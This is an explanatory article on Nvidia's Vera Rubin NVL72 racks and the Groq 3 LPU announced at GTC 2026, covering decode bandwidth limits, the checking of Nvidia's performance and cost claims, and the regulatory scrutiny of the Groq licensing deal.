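# Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform and Groq 3 LPX inference racks, announced at GTC 2026

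## The GTC 2026 announcement and the terms needed to follow it

Vera Rubin is Nvidia's family of chips and computer racks for training and running artificial intelligence models. It is named after the American astronomer Vera Rubin and succeeds Grace Blackwell, whose racks Nvidia began shipping in 2024. Nvidia dominates the AI chip market with its GPUs (graphics processing units), which began as processors for computer graphics and now do most of the arithmetic in AI. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) cites estimates that GPUs account for roughly 80% of AI chip revenue and that Nvidia will hold 70–75% of the market through the decade.

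On 16 March 2026, at its GTC conference in San Jose, California, Nvidia presented Vera Rubin as a platform of seven chips built into five kinds of racks (tall cabinets of computer trays). Jensen Huang, then the chief executive, called it "one giant supercomputer". Nvidia (2026) said in a press release that day that the seven chips were "in full production" and promised products from its partners in the second half of the year.

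| Part | Kind | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Vera CPU | Chip | Runs ordinary programs and feeds work to the GPUs |
| Rubin GPU | Chip | Does most of the arithmetic in training and running models |
| NVLink 6 switch | Chip | Joins the GPUs inside a rack |
| ConnectX-9 SuperNIC | Chip | Connects a server to the network between racks |
| BlueField-4 DPU | Chip | Handles storage, security and other housekeeping |
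| Spectrum-6 switch | Chip | Directs Ethernet traffic between racks |
| Groq 3 LPU | Chip | Speeds up the writing of a model's output |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Rack | 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs, for training and running models |
| Groq 3 LPX | Rack | 256 Groq chips that work alongside an NVL72 |
| Vera CPU rack | Rack | Up to 256 CPUs, for the programs that AI agents run |
| BlueField-4 STX | Rack | Stores what models have computed about earlier text |
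| Spectrum-6 SPX | Rack | Switches that connect all the other racks |

Nvidia (2026) had already launched six of the seven chips on 5 January at the CES trade show in Las Vegas, in the NVL72 rack and in a smaller board with eight GPUs. In March it added the Groq 3 LPU, or language processing unit, based on technology it had licensed from the start-up Groq the previous December. CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU Into New Data* (2026) reported that the LPX, CPU, storage and network racks were also new. Nvidia had, however, described the storage idea in January.

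At GTC 2026, Nvidia no longer featured the Rubin CPX, a GPU it had announced in September 2025 for prefill, the first phase of answering a request. A spokesperson told CRN that the company was concentrating on LPX, which speeds up decode, the second phase. Much of the platform's design follows from the difference between the two phases.

### How a language model answers a request

Inference is running a trained model to produce output. The model works on tokens, units of text about as long as a short word or part of one. When someone sends it a long document and a question, it first processes all their tokens together, in a phase called prefill. In the next phase, decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, passing each new token through all its layers to get the next. It cannot start on a token before it has settled the previous one, because the previous token is part of its input.

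Most current language models are stacks of near-identical layers. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers and 70 billion parameters (also called weights, the numbers fixed in training). Inside a layer, each token is a long list of numbers, and the layer performs two operations on it.

Attention comes first. It relates the token to the ones before it. From the token's numbers the layer computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the query with the keys of all the tokens so far, turns the scores into shares that add up to one, and uses those shares to take a weighted average of the values. In the usual notation, with d_k for the length of a key:

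Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) · V

The feed-forward network (FFN) then processes the token independently of other tokens, using fixed weights. Patel and Singh estimate that the FFN accounts for about two thirds of a typical model's parameters and arithmetic.

The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the answer grows, so the system stores them instead of computing them again. This store is the KV cache. Attention runs several times in parallel within a layer, in so-called heads, and the size of the cache is

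2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number

where the 2 stands for one key and one value. Llama 3 70B has 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers each. At two bytes per number its cache takes 1.3 GB for a context of about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 GB for 128,000, against 140 GB for the weights themselves. Older designs fare much worse: GPT-3, stretched to that length, would need 618 GB of cache for 350 GB of weights. Newer models share or compress keys and values between heads largely in order to shrink this figure.

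Many large models also split the feed-forward network into a mixture of experts (MoE). Each layer has many feed-forward networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Mistral AI's Mixtral 8×7B has 46.7 billion parameters but uses only 12.9 billion for any one token. This reduces arithmetic but not memory use, since the next token may need any of the experts and the system must keep them all loaded.

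### Why memory speed limits decode

During prefill, a chip fetches a weight from memory once and applies it to thousands of tokens. During decode for a single user, it has to fetch the same weight again for every token, because the model is far too big to stay next to the arithmetic circuits. Llama 3 70B takes up 140 GB, while an H100, an Nvidia GPU two generations older than Rubin, has about 50 MB of fast cache. The chip also has to fetch the KV cache again for each new token, since every new token attends to all the earlier ones.

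Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, puts the simplest case into a formula. For a model without experts, on one chip and with a short context,

time per token = max( p·N / B , 2·N·b / C )

Here N is the number of parameters, p is the number of bytes per parameter, B is the memory bandwidth (bytes read per second), b is the number of requests the chip handles together, and C is the number of arithmetic operations it can do per second. The first term is the time to read the weights, and the second is the time to do the arithmetic. The two overlap, so the total time is the longer of the two.

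Nvidia lists a Rubin GPU at 22 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth and 50 petaflops (50 million billion operations per second) in its 4-bit format. With 4-bit weights, Llama 3 70B takes up 35 GB. Reading those weights takes 1.6 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one user takes about 0.003 milliseconds. With only one user, the arithmetic circuits would sit idle more than 99% of the time, and keeping them busy would take about 570 simultaneous requests. These estimates use peak figures and leave out the KV cache, so they are rough, but a gap of several hundredfold leaves plenty of room for error.

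Decode can take much longer than prefill. In a worked example for a 70-billion-parameter model, *Inference Arithmetic* calculates 36.6 milliseconds for prefill and about 13 seconds for the 1,024 tokens of the answer. Decode's share is even larger for models that reason at length before they answer, and *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (2026) found that this work happens almost entirely in decode.

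Chip design has moved in the wrong direction for this. Ma and Patterson (2026) calculate in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. Both work at Google, which makes a rival chip, but their criticism applies to Google's chips too.

The rule that prefill needs computing power and decode needs memory speed has exceptions. *SPAD* (2025), a proposal for separate prefill and decode chips, reports simulations in which a prompt of only 64 tokens makes prefill sensitive to memory speed and large batches make decode sensitive to computing power. With 256 requests at a time, the proposed decode chips were slower than an H100, so the case for a special decode chip depends on small batches.

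### Throughput against interactivity

Batches matter because there is a tradeoff between two measures of speed, throughput and interactivity. Throughput is the number of tokens per second a system delivers to all its users combined, often stated per megawatt of power. Interactivity is the number of tokens per second one user receives.

Serving more users at once raises throughput because they share the reading of the weights: the chip fetches a weight once and applies it to everyone's next token. They can't share the KV cache in the same way, as imec's *What is your GPU* points out, because each user brings a different text. The time per token is then roughly

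(weights + users × KV cache per user) / memory bandwidth

and each added user makes all the others wait a little longer. The table applies this to Llama 3 70B on one Rubin GPU, with 4-bit weights, a 16-bit cache and Nvidia's peak bandwidth.

| Context per user | Users | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 1 | 605 | 605 |
| 4,000 tokens | 64 | 182 | 11,600 |
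| 128,000 tokens | 1 | 282 | 282 |
| 128,000 tokens | 5 | 88 | 440 |

With short contexts, going from one user to 64 multiplies throughput by 19 and cuts each user's speed by 70%, which is a good trade-off for most services. With long contexts, the trade-off is poor, and the GPU can serve at most five users at once because a sixth user's cache would not fit in its memory. All of these numbers are theoretical upper limits. *Inference Arithmetic* compares its estimates with benchmark results and finds that real systems reach 20–50% of the theoretical throughput.

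An operator therefore has to choose a point on a curve, which Nvidia plots as tokens per second per user against tokens per second per megawatt. Many of Nvidia's performance claims for Vera Rubin refer to a single point on this curve. At the Hot Chips conference in 2026, its engineers showed the curve for Rubin GPUs alone, and ServeTheHome noted that overall performance "can drop pretty hard" towards the fast end. Nvidia intends the LPX racks for that end of the curve.

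### Memory, networks and number formats

A GPU keeps the model in HBM (high-bandwidth memory), stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. An LPU uses SRAM, memory built into the processor itself, which is much faster but takes up a lot of silicon per bit. A Rubin GPU has 288 GB of HBM, while a Groq 3 LPU has 0.5 GB of SRAM, which it reads at 150 terabytes per second, about seven times the GPU's rate. Llama 3 70B in an 8-bit format would easily fit on one Rubin GPU but would need at least 140 LPUs. Ma and Patterson consider SRAM alone insufficient for this reason. By their account, models soon outgrew the chips of both Groq and its competitor Cerebras, and both companies later had to add external memory.

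Even with HBM, the largest models need many chips. Splitting a model across chips also makes it faster, because each chip reads only its share of the weights, but the chips then have to combine their partial results. Erdil models this as four exchanges per layer, or 320 per token for an 80-layer model. At 3 microseconds each, the exchanges would take about a millisecond per token, compared with the 1.6 milliseconds a single Rubin GPU needs to read the model's 4-bit weights. Beyond some number of chips, adding more makes each token slower.

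A rack therefore uses special links, called a scale-up network, to join its chips so tightly that software can treat them as one processor. Nvidia's scale-up network is NVLink, which gives each Rubin GPU 3.6 terabytes per second. The LPX rack has its own direct links between LPUs. A scale-out network connects racks to one another over Ethernet or InfiniBand, a rival standard common in supercomputers. It reaches much further than a scale-up network but carries much less data. Boyle's *NVIDIA DGX SuperPOD Sets the Stage for Rubin-Based Systems* lists 800 gigabits per second, or 0.1 terabytes per second, for both Ethernet and InfiniBand.

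A model's speed depends partly on its number format. A parameter takes two bytes in a 16-bit format, one in FP8 and about half a byte in NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format. Halving the bytes halves the reading time in decode, and chips also do more operations per second on shorter numbers, but shorter numbers are less precise. Patel and Singh report that good methods compress weights to three or four bits with minimal loss, but that the values passing between layers are harder to shorten because a few of them are around a hundred times larger than the rest. Speeds stated in different formats are not comparable, and Nvidia states the Rubin GPU's 50 petaflops in NVFP4 but the arithmetic speed of the LPX trays in FP8.

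### Agents and the "AI factory"

Nvidia built its March presentation around agents, programs in which a model works through a task in many steps and uses tools, for instance to search files or run code it has written. The company says these systems can use up to 15 times as many tokens as traditional AI applications. StorageReview's *NVIDIA GTC 2026* (2026) reports that Huang's keynote called this a fourth "scaling law", agentic scaling, in which AI systems talk to other AI systems as well as to people, but it is more a forecast of demand than a law.

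The technical argument is stronger. After each step the agent's output and the tool's result join the context for the next step, so that over hundreds of steps the context can reach hundreds of thousands of tokens, as Nvidia explained in an August 2026 post. That means a large KV cache, which the system must either keep somewhere or rebuild by running prefill again. The delays also add up. Nvidia's post compares writing 5,000 tokens in 1.5 seconds with writing them in 50 seconds at 100 tokens per second. For a chatbot this is the difference between a short wait and a tedious one. An agent that wrote as much at each of 100 steps would spend two and a half minutes on it in the one case and 83 minutes in the other. (The faster speed comes from a test with a 31-billion-parameter model, tiny beside the trillion-parameter models that Nvidia has in mind for LPX.)

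Faster decoding does not speed up the tools, which run on CPUs. Ian Buck, Nvidia's vice president for hyperscale and high-performance computing, told reporters that CPUs have to finish tool calls quickly to keep the GPUs and the rest of the data centre busy. Nvidia uses this argument to justify selling a rack of CPUs next to the GPUs, and it cites the growing cache as the reason for the storage rack.

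Nvidia calls a data centre equipped in this way an "AI factory". Nvidia's *What Is an AI Factory?* says the main product is intelligence, "measured by token throughput". The idea is that the power supply limits what a site can produce, so its revenue per second is the megawatts available, times the tokens per second from each megawatt, times the price of a token. A buyer who accepts this will compare whole sites by revenue and worry less about the price of a chip. This reasoning also suits a company that wants to sell processors, storage and switches together, and TechInformed's *Nvidia turns Rubin into a full AI factory pitch* interprets the announcement as an offer of a packaged system more than of a chip.

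The price is the least certain number in Nvidia's revenue calculation. Nvidia promised up to ten times the "revenue opportunity" of Blackwell for trillion-parameter models, and Buck's example had a provider charging $45 per million output tokens at 500 tokens per second per user. At that rate, one uninterrupted stream costs $81 an hour. Some agents may well be worth that to the people who run them, but the tenfold figure depends on enough customers paying that price, which can't be determined from hardware specifications.

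## The Vera Rubin NVL72 rack

The Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 Rubin GPUs, performs most of the platform's arithmetic. It keeps the general layout of two earlier Blackwell racks, the GB200 NVL72 (2024) and the GB300 NVL72 (2025), which uses the improved Blackwell Ultra chip. Nvidia's main claims for the new rack compare it with the GB200, although a buyer in 2026 would more likely compare it with the GB300.

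### The Rubin GPU

A Rubin GPU is a package of several pieces of silicon, or dies. Two do the arithmetic. Each is about as large as a chip-printing machine can expose at once, so Nvidia joins two with a fast internal link, and software treats the pair as one GPU. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the GPU on its N3P process, a 3-nanometre technology, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Packs 336 Billion Transistors*. Smaller dies connect the GPU to the CPU and to other GPUs. Eight stacks of HBM4, the latest generation of HBM, hold 288 GB.

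The package has about 60% more transistors than a Blackwell GPU but does 3.5 times as much 4-bit arithmetic as the GPU in a GB200. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, trace the gain to three changes. The number of processing units went from 160 to 224, the circuits that multiply matrices became twice as wide, and the clock speed rose from 1.90 to 2.38 GHz:

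1.4 × 2 × 1.25 = 3.5

The wider circuits only help with 4-bit and 8-bit numbers. In 16-bit formats the gain is about 1.6-fold.

This calculation gives 35 petaflops, while Nvidia advertises 50. The higher number assumes sparsity, as Nvidia acknowledges in a footnote to its specifications. A chip can finish sooner by skipping multiplications by zero. Several generations of Nvidia GPUs could already do this with weights, as long as two out of every four were zero, but hardly anyone used the feature because it meant deleting half the weights and retraining the model. Rubin applies the same two-in-four pattern to intermediate results while the model runs. In attention, it computes all the scores of a query against the keys, keeps two of every four, and uses only those for the softmax and the multiplication by the values.

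It is unclear whether this harms the model's answers. In February, Chu and colleagues understood the feature as removing only zeros, which would not reduce accuracy, though they added that many engineers were sceptical. By July, Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), also writing for SemiAnalysis, described it in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* as discarding half the attention scores, and pointed out that Nvidia had published no accuracy data. The loss of accuracy may well be small, since a few tokens usually get most of the attention, but 35 petaflops, which is also Nvidia's figure for training, is the safer number for comparing Rubin with other chips.

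Rubin can also read weights in a compressed 3-bit form. Each weight is a number from 0 to 7 that points to an entry in a table of eight values. Each block of 512 weights shares one 64-bit table, which adds 0.125 bits per weight, for a total of 3.125. Ibarra and colleagues calculate that this would shrink the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, from about 1,490 GB in a 4-bit format to 1,094 GB, so they would fit on four GPUs instead of six. Decode should also be faster. How much accuracy a model loses will depend on how well software chooses the eight values.

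Memory speed matters more for decode than any of this, and Nvidia has changed its figure twice. In March 2025 it advertised 13 TB/s for Rubin. To catch up with a rival AMD chip, it then raised the target to 22 TB/s, which meant asking memory makers for speeds well above the industry standard. Chu and colleagues reported in February that the suppliers were struggling, and expected the first GPUs to reach about 20 TB/s. Nvidia still gave "up to 22 TB/s" in July, but Amir (2026) reported in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* that it had quietly lowered the specification by the end of October. At the current 19.2 TB/s, a GPU needs 1.8 milliseconds to read the 4-bit weights of Llama 3 70B, up from 1.6 at 22 TB/s.

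### From one GPU to a rack

Each Vera CPU serves two GPUs. It has 88 Nvidia-designed cores and exchanges data with its GPUs at 1.8 TB/s, so KV caches can overflow from HBM into the CPU's memory. A rack has up to 54 TB of CPU memory, but that amount may shrink. According to an industry analysis described in Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Reportedly Cuts Vera Rubin Memory Capacity as HBM4 Costs Rise*, Nvidia is switching to 96 GB memory modules, which would leave about 28 TB at eight modules per CPU. Nvidia has not confirmed the change.

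Each board holds two GPUs and a CPU, each compute tray holds two boards, and the rack has 18 compute trays, for a total of 72 GPUs. Another nine trays hold four NVLink 6 switch chips each. What Nvidia calls the spine runs behind the trays and connects every GPU to the switches. It consists of four cartridges with 5,000 copper cables, which total more than two miles in length. The rack weighs about 1.8 tonnes.

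The rack's totals are simply 72 times the figures for one GPU:

| | One GPU | Rack |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit arithmetic, with sparsity | 50 petaflops | 3.6 exaflops |
| 4-bit arithmetic, without sparsity | 35 petaflops | 2.5 exaflops |
| HBM4 capacity | 288 GB | 20.7 TB |
| HBM4 bandwidth, March 2026 | 22 TB/s | 1.6 PB/s |
| HBM4 bandwidth, lowered | 19.2 TB/s | 1.4 PB/s |
| NVLink bandwidth, March 2026 | 3.6 TB/s | 260 TB/s |
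| NVLink bandwidth, lowered | 3 TB/s | 216 TB/s |

Nvidia thus cut NVLink by 17%, more than the 13% cut to memory, and the trouble with HBM4 does not explain the NVLink cut. The smaller eight-GPU board lost even more. PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait* (2026), a Hungarian report on the changes, lists the board's memory bandwidth as 130 TB/s, down from 176, and its capacity as 2 TB, down from 2.3.

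The listed bandwidth of the rack's connection to the ordinary network rose from 28.8 to 32.4 TB/s, which looks like a change in counting. Each compute tray has eight ConnectX-9 network cards that carry 0.2 TB/s each, adding both directions, for a total of 28.8 TB/s across 18 trays. Counting the BlueField-4 in each tray, which is as fast as one of those cards, brings the total to exactly 32.4 TB/s.

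At GTC 2025 Nvidia called this rack NVL144, because Huang had decided to count compute dies and each of the 72 GPUs has two. In late December 2025 the company went back to counting whole GPUs. Articles from 2025 about a Rubin NVL144 therefore describe the NVL72, but Nvidia has since reused the name for a planned rack with 144 complete Rubin Ultra GPUs.

### Why mixture-of-experts models need a large NVLink group

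A group of 72 tightly linked GPUs is especially useful for mixture-of-experts models, because it lets an operator spread the experts across more GPUs. Suppose a layer has 256 experts and sends each token to eight of them, and each GPU serves 64 users. With eight GPUs, each GPU holds 32 of the layer's experts, and each expert processes about 16 tokens per step from the 512 users. With 64 GPUs, each GPU holds only four experts, and each expert processes about 128 tokens per step from the 4,096 users. Each GPU then reads an eighth as many expert weights per step and uses each weight for eight times as many tokens, so users get their tokens sooner and the whole system produces more.

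Spreading experts across GPUs creates traffic, because at every mixture-of-experts layer the GPUs have to send each token's numbers to wherever its experts are and then collect the results. Even after the cut, NVLink gives each GPU 3 TB/s for this, while its two network cards provide a combined 0.4 TB/s, so the traffic is much easier to handle inside a rack than across several.

Delay matters as much as bandwidth because the exchanges are small and frequent. Ibarra and colleagues write that Blackwell's NVLink had delays several times longer than those of the links between Google's or Amazon's AI chips. Rubin shortens these delays by letting the receiving GPU count the pieces of data as they arrive, so it can detect when a transfer is complete without an extra exchange of messages. Rubin GPUs also no longer have to rewrite a record in memory each time they move on to another expert's weights.

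### Trays without cables

Cables inside the compute trays were the main cause of assembly faults in the Blackwell racks, according to Chu and colleagues. The network cards sat at the back of the tray and the sockets at the front, and the signal between them was too fast to travel that far across a circuit board, so workers had to thread delicate cables through a crowded tray. For Vera Rubin, Nvidia moved the network cards to the front, right behind the sockets. The signal between the CPU and the network cards now travels the long distance instead. It runs at 64 gigabits per second per lane rather than 200, which is slow enough to cross half a metre of high-quality circuit board.

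The parts of a tray now plug into a board across its middle. Nvidia says a tray takes five minutes to assemble, down from nearly two hours. The boards add cost, however. Chu and colleagues estimate that a rack has about 2.3 times as much high-grade circuit board as a GB300 rack, but they expect savings in assembly and fewer faulty trays to more than offset the extra cost.

Operators can also replace a switch tray while the rack keeps running, and Nvidia says the rack can run for a time with several trays missing. Each tray holds a ninth of the switch chips, so removing one should reduce NVLink bandwidth by about a ninth if the traffic spreads evenly. The connections at the back of the rack gave GB200 customers a lot of trouble in the first months, and it is expensive to have 72 GPUs sit idle because of one faulty switch.

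### A quarter of the GPUs for training

Nvidia makes three main performance claims for the rack, all with the GB200 NVL72 as the baseline.

| Claim | Workload |
|---|---|
| One-fourth of the GPUs for training | Mixture-of-experts model with 10 trillion parameters, trained on 100 trillion tokens in one month |
| Up to 10 times the tokens per megawatt | Kimi K2 Thinking, with 32,000 tokens of input and 8,000 of output |
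| One-tenth of the cost per million tokens | The same as for tokens per megawatt |

The training claim is the easiest to accept. It is a projection, and Nvidia's footnote does not give the number format, but a Rubin GPU does 3.5 times as much dense arithmetic as a GB200 GPU in both 4-bit and 8-bit formats. Faster memory and links could plausibly supply the further 14% needed to reach 4 times, so nearly all of the gain would come from the hardware. The gain would not hold for a developer who trains in 16-bit formats, where the arithmetic is only 1.6 times as fast.

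There is no independent test of Rubin's training performance yet. MLPerf, a set of benchmarks run by the industry consortium MLCommons, includes training, but Nvidia entered only Blackwell systems in the June 2026 round. In that round the GB300 trained up to 1.6 times as fast as the GB200, according to Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks*. The claim that Rubin needs a quarter of the GPUs could therefore become about two-fifths when measured against the GB300. Nvidia has also published a cost comparison for post-training, the later stage in which developers turn a model into an agent. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Aims Vera Rubin at Agentic Post-Training With Proven CoreWeave Results* cautions that nearly every number in that comparison comes from Nvidia or its partners.

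### Ten times the tokens per megawatt

The second claim is harder to reconcile with the specifications. A Rubin GPU has 3.5 times the dense 4-bit arithmetic throughput of a GPU in the GB200 and, at 19.2 TB/s, 2.4 times the memory bandwidth. Chu and colleagues put the power of a board with two GPUs and a CPU at about 4,800 watts, 1.6 times the 3,000 watts of the Blackwell version. Rubin therefore has 2.2 times the arithmetic throughput per watt and 1.5 times the bandwidth per watt. Even with full sparsity, the gain in arithmetic throughput per watt would be only about threefold.

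But the comparison is at equal interactivity, which can multiply a modest hardware gain. Take Llama 3 70B on a single GPU, with 35 GB of weights. At 200 tokens per second per user, a Blackwell GPU with 8 TB/s of bandwidth can read 40 GB per token, which leaves 5 GB for the users' KV caches after the weights. A Rubin GPU can read 96 GB, which leaves 61 GB, enough for 12 times as many users. At 80 tokens per second, Blackwell has 65 GB left and Rubin has 205 GB, a ratio of about three. Dividing by 1.6 for Rubin's extra power gives a gain per watt of nearly 8 at 200 tokens per second and about 2 at 80. This estimate is crude, since the models in question run on many GPUs at once, but it shows how much the gain can depend on the speed at which the chips are compared.

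Nvidia's chart for the "up to 10 times" claim covers speeds from 50 to 450 tokens per second per user, and the figure refers to the widest gap in that range. The first measurement came in July 2026 from CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia GPUs. CoreWeave ran DeepSeek R1, an open model with 671 billion parameters, in the NVFP4 format on the Vera Rubin and GB200 racks. Vera Rubin produced 10 times as many tokens per megawatt.

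Ibarra and colleagues looked at what lay behind this number. It applies at about 150 tokens per second per user, with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, and CoreWeave's GB200 results dated from 2025, when the software for that rack was still immature. They compared the Vera Rubin results with their own measurements from July 2026 as well, taken from InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's public benchmark. These are the ratios in tokens per megawatt:

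| Tokens per second, each user | Lead over GB200 with 2025 software | Lead over GB300 in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 100 | Under 3 at the slow end | About 2 |
| 150 | About 10 | Between 2 and 4 |
| 200 | About 6 | About 4 |
| 300 | GB200 cannot reach this speed | 5.4 |
| 350 | GB200 cannot reach this speed | GB300 cannot reach this speed |

The 5.4-fold lead over the GB300 is unrepresentative, because at 300 tokens per second the GB300 is at its limit. For most services, the lead over a current rack is therefore two- to fourfold. Ibarra and colleagues' summary gives 5.4 as the lead over the GB200, but their detailed comparison gives it as the lead over the GB300.

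Part of the tenfold figure may come from progress in software. Nvidia reported in April that the GB300's throughput on DeepSeek R1 had increased up to 2.7-fold in six months on the same hardware. If the old GB200 results lacked a gain of that size, adjusting for it would reduce the tenfold figure to 3.7, close to the measured lead over the GB300. But Vera Rubin's software was new in July and will presumably improve too, so Ibarra and colleagues consider a comparison between two young systems fair in some respects. Such a comparison is still little help to a buyer deciding which rack to order now.

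Other features of the test probably worked against Vera Rubin. DeepSeek R1 is small by 2026 standards, and a single short exchange makes little use of the larger memory. The rack was an engineering sample with no network connection to other racks. However, SemiAnalysis did not verify CoreWeave's numbers, and CoreWeave has Vera Rubin capacity to sell.

The September 2026 MLPerf inference round is closer to an independent check, because MLCommons sets the rules and publishes the results. Nvidia entered the NVL72 as a preview, the category for systems not yet generally available. The ratios below are calculated from the scores in Nvidia's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub*. The GB300 entry used four racks in two of the DeepSeek tests, so its scores for those tests are divided by four here.

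| Model | Speed requirement | Throughput relative to a GB300 rack |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | None | 1.75 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80 milliseconds per token | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15 milliseconds per token | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | None | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | Answer within 12 seconds | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | Answer within 1.5 seconds | 3.7 |

Nvidia advertises the 3.7-fold lead. As in CoreWeave's test, the lead grows as the required speed rises, but even the strictest DeepSeek test requires only 67 tokens per second per user, well below the speeds at which Vera Rubin does best. These ratios are also per rack, and a Vera Rubin rack uses more power. If the whole rack uses 1.6 times as much power, as the boards do, the lead per watt is between 1.1-fold and 2.3-fold.

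In August Nvidia reported a far larger gain of up to 30 times the tokens per megawatt of a GB300, this time running the much larger model DeepSeek V4-Pro at 160 tokens per second per user. The test used AgentX, a SemiAnalysis benchmark that replays recorded sessions of a coding agent. The replay keeps the growing contexts and the pauses for tool calls, so it fills memory with KV caches as real agents do, which should favour Rubin. Still, none of Rubin's specifications is close to 30 times the GB300's. The gain was probably so large because the GB300 was close to its limit at that speed, as it was at 300 tokens per second in the simpler test. Nvidia ran the benchmark itself and published the result before SemiAnalysis had reviewed it.

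### One-tenth of the cost per token

Nvidia bases its cost claim on the same model and baseline. Its chart plots the cost per million tokens against latency, from 20 to 40 seconds. If this is the time for the whole answer of 8,000 tokens, every user gets at least 200 to 400 tokens per second, a range that the Blackwell racks reach with difficulty or not at all.

Making tokens cheaper also takes more than a faster GPU, because the GPU now costs more. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that owning and running a Rubin GPU costs $3.57 an hour, including electricity and the building, compared with $1.84 for a GB200 and $2.36 for a GB300. For tokens to cost a tenth of what they do on a GB200, each Rubin GPU would have to produce about 19 times as many per hour. The gains in bandwidth and dense arithmetic alone should cut the cost per token by a factor of 1.2 to 1.8.

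The measurements fit that estimate at ordinary speeds. Ibarra and colleagues find that Vera Rubin is about 1.5 times cheaper per token than a GB200 running current software at up to 100 tokens per second per user, and about three times cheaper at 200 to 250. Even compared with the GB200's 2025 results, it is at most about eight times cheaper. At 350 tokens per second, which Blackwell cannot reach, Vera Rubin produces a million output tokens for $4.18. IT Brief New Zealand reported that Nvidia claimed in August up to 35 times lower cost than the GB300, but this figure comes from the same AgentX runs as the factor of 30.

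AI has been getting cheaper much faster than any of these hardware gains would suggest. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year from all causes. That includes savings from smaller models that do the work of larger ones, whereas Nvidia's comparison runs the same model on different racks. At Epoch AI's rate, costs would fall 169-fold over the roughly two years between the GB200 and Vera Rubin. On a logarithmic scale, Nvidia's tenfold reduction, taken at face value, would account for 45% of that decline, and the reductions of 1.5 to 3 times that SemiAnalysis found against current software would account for 8 to 21%.

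## The Groq 3 chip, its licensed design and its manufacture by Samsung

The Vera Rubin NVL72 has its largest lead over Blackwell at several hundred tokens per second per user, but its total output is already falling steeply at those speeds. For higher speeds, Nvidia sells the Groq 3 LPU (model number LP30). Engineers at the start-up Groq developed the chip, and Samsung makes it. Nvidia licensed the technology less than three months before the launch.

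### The December 2025 deal

Jonathan Ross, a former Google engineer who helped invent its TPU chips, founded Groq in 2016. On 24 December 2025 Groq announced that it had licensed its inference technology to Nvidia, and that Ross, president Sunny Madra and other employees would join Nvidia. The licence is non-exclusive, so Groq can in principle license the same technology to others. Groq remains an independent company under a new chief executive, Simon Edwards, and still runs its inference service, GroqCloud, but most of the team that designed the chips has left for Nvidia.

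CNBC reported a price of $20 billion, which would make the Groq deal Nvidia's largest purchase to date. Nvidia told TechCrunch that it was not acquiring the whole company, according to ARY News' *Nvidia signs licensing deal with AI rival Groq, hires founder Jonathan Ross* (2025). Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) gives a total of $17 billion, with $13 billion paid at closing and $4 billion due within a year. The $3 billion difference may be retention pay for the engineers, which companies usually book separately, but this is a guess.

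The annual report also shows that Nvidia bought no shares, customer contracts or existing products. Nvidia valued the technology at $2.5 billion, based on what it would cost to recreate, and gave it a useful life of five years. It recorded another $14.4 billion, about 85% of the price, as goodwill, which is the part of a purchase price that exceeds the value of the identifiable assets. It attributed the goodwill mainly to the workforce and to future development of the technology.

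Under the accounting policy in the same report, goodwill arises when Nvidia acquires a business. Nvidia's accountants therefore treated the deal as the purchase of a business, although Nvidia had bought none of the company's shares. Accounting standards and merger law apply different tests, so the deal could count as a business purchase in the accounts without being a merger in law, but the accounting treatment makes it harder to describe the deal as merely a licence.

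### Did the deal avoid merger review?

In the United States, companies have to report large mergers to regulators, who can try to block them, but a non-exclusive licence followed by some hiring looks like ordinary business. Critics call this a "reverse acquihire". Nvidia had already made a similar deal in September 2025 with Enfabrica, a start-up that develops connections between AI chips.

In *Nvidia*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026) consider the Groq deal an acquisition in almost every practical respect. They think a formal takeover would probably have failed an antitrust review, given Nvidia's market share. The licence also saved time, since Nvidia could start working with Groq's designs and staff immediately.

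Regulators had already begun to look at such deals. In January 2026 the chair of the Federal Trade Commission announced an investigation of acquihires by large technology companies. In a letter the next month, US senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) urged the commission and the Justice Department not to let companies use acquihires to avoid the usual reviews. Warren and Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Huang on 19 March, three days after he presented the LPU.

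They base their legal argument on a federal merger notification rule, which requires regulators to ignore any device companies use to avoid the duty to notify and to apply the law to the substance of the transaction. On economic grounds, they argue that a non-exclusive licence is worth much less to other companies once the people who could improve the technology all work for Nvidia. They also point out that OpenAI had been considering Groq's chips for some of its inference, that the talks ended after the deal, and that OpenAI later agreed to buy 3 gigawatts of inference capacity from Nvidia.

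The Justice Department had opened an inquiry soon after the deal and sent Nvidia a formal request for information. The inquiry became public only in September, when the New York Times reported it (Reuters, *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports*, 2026). The department could fine Nvidia but is unlikely to try to reverse the deal. An Nvidia spokesperson called Groq's story a prime example of "the American system working as designed" to promote innovation and benefit consumers.

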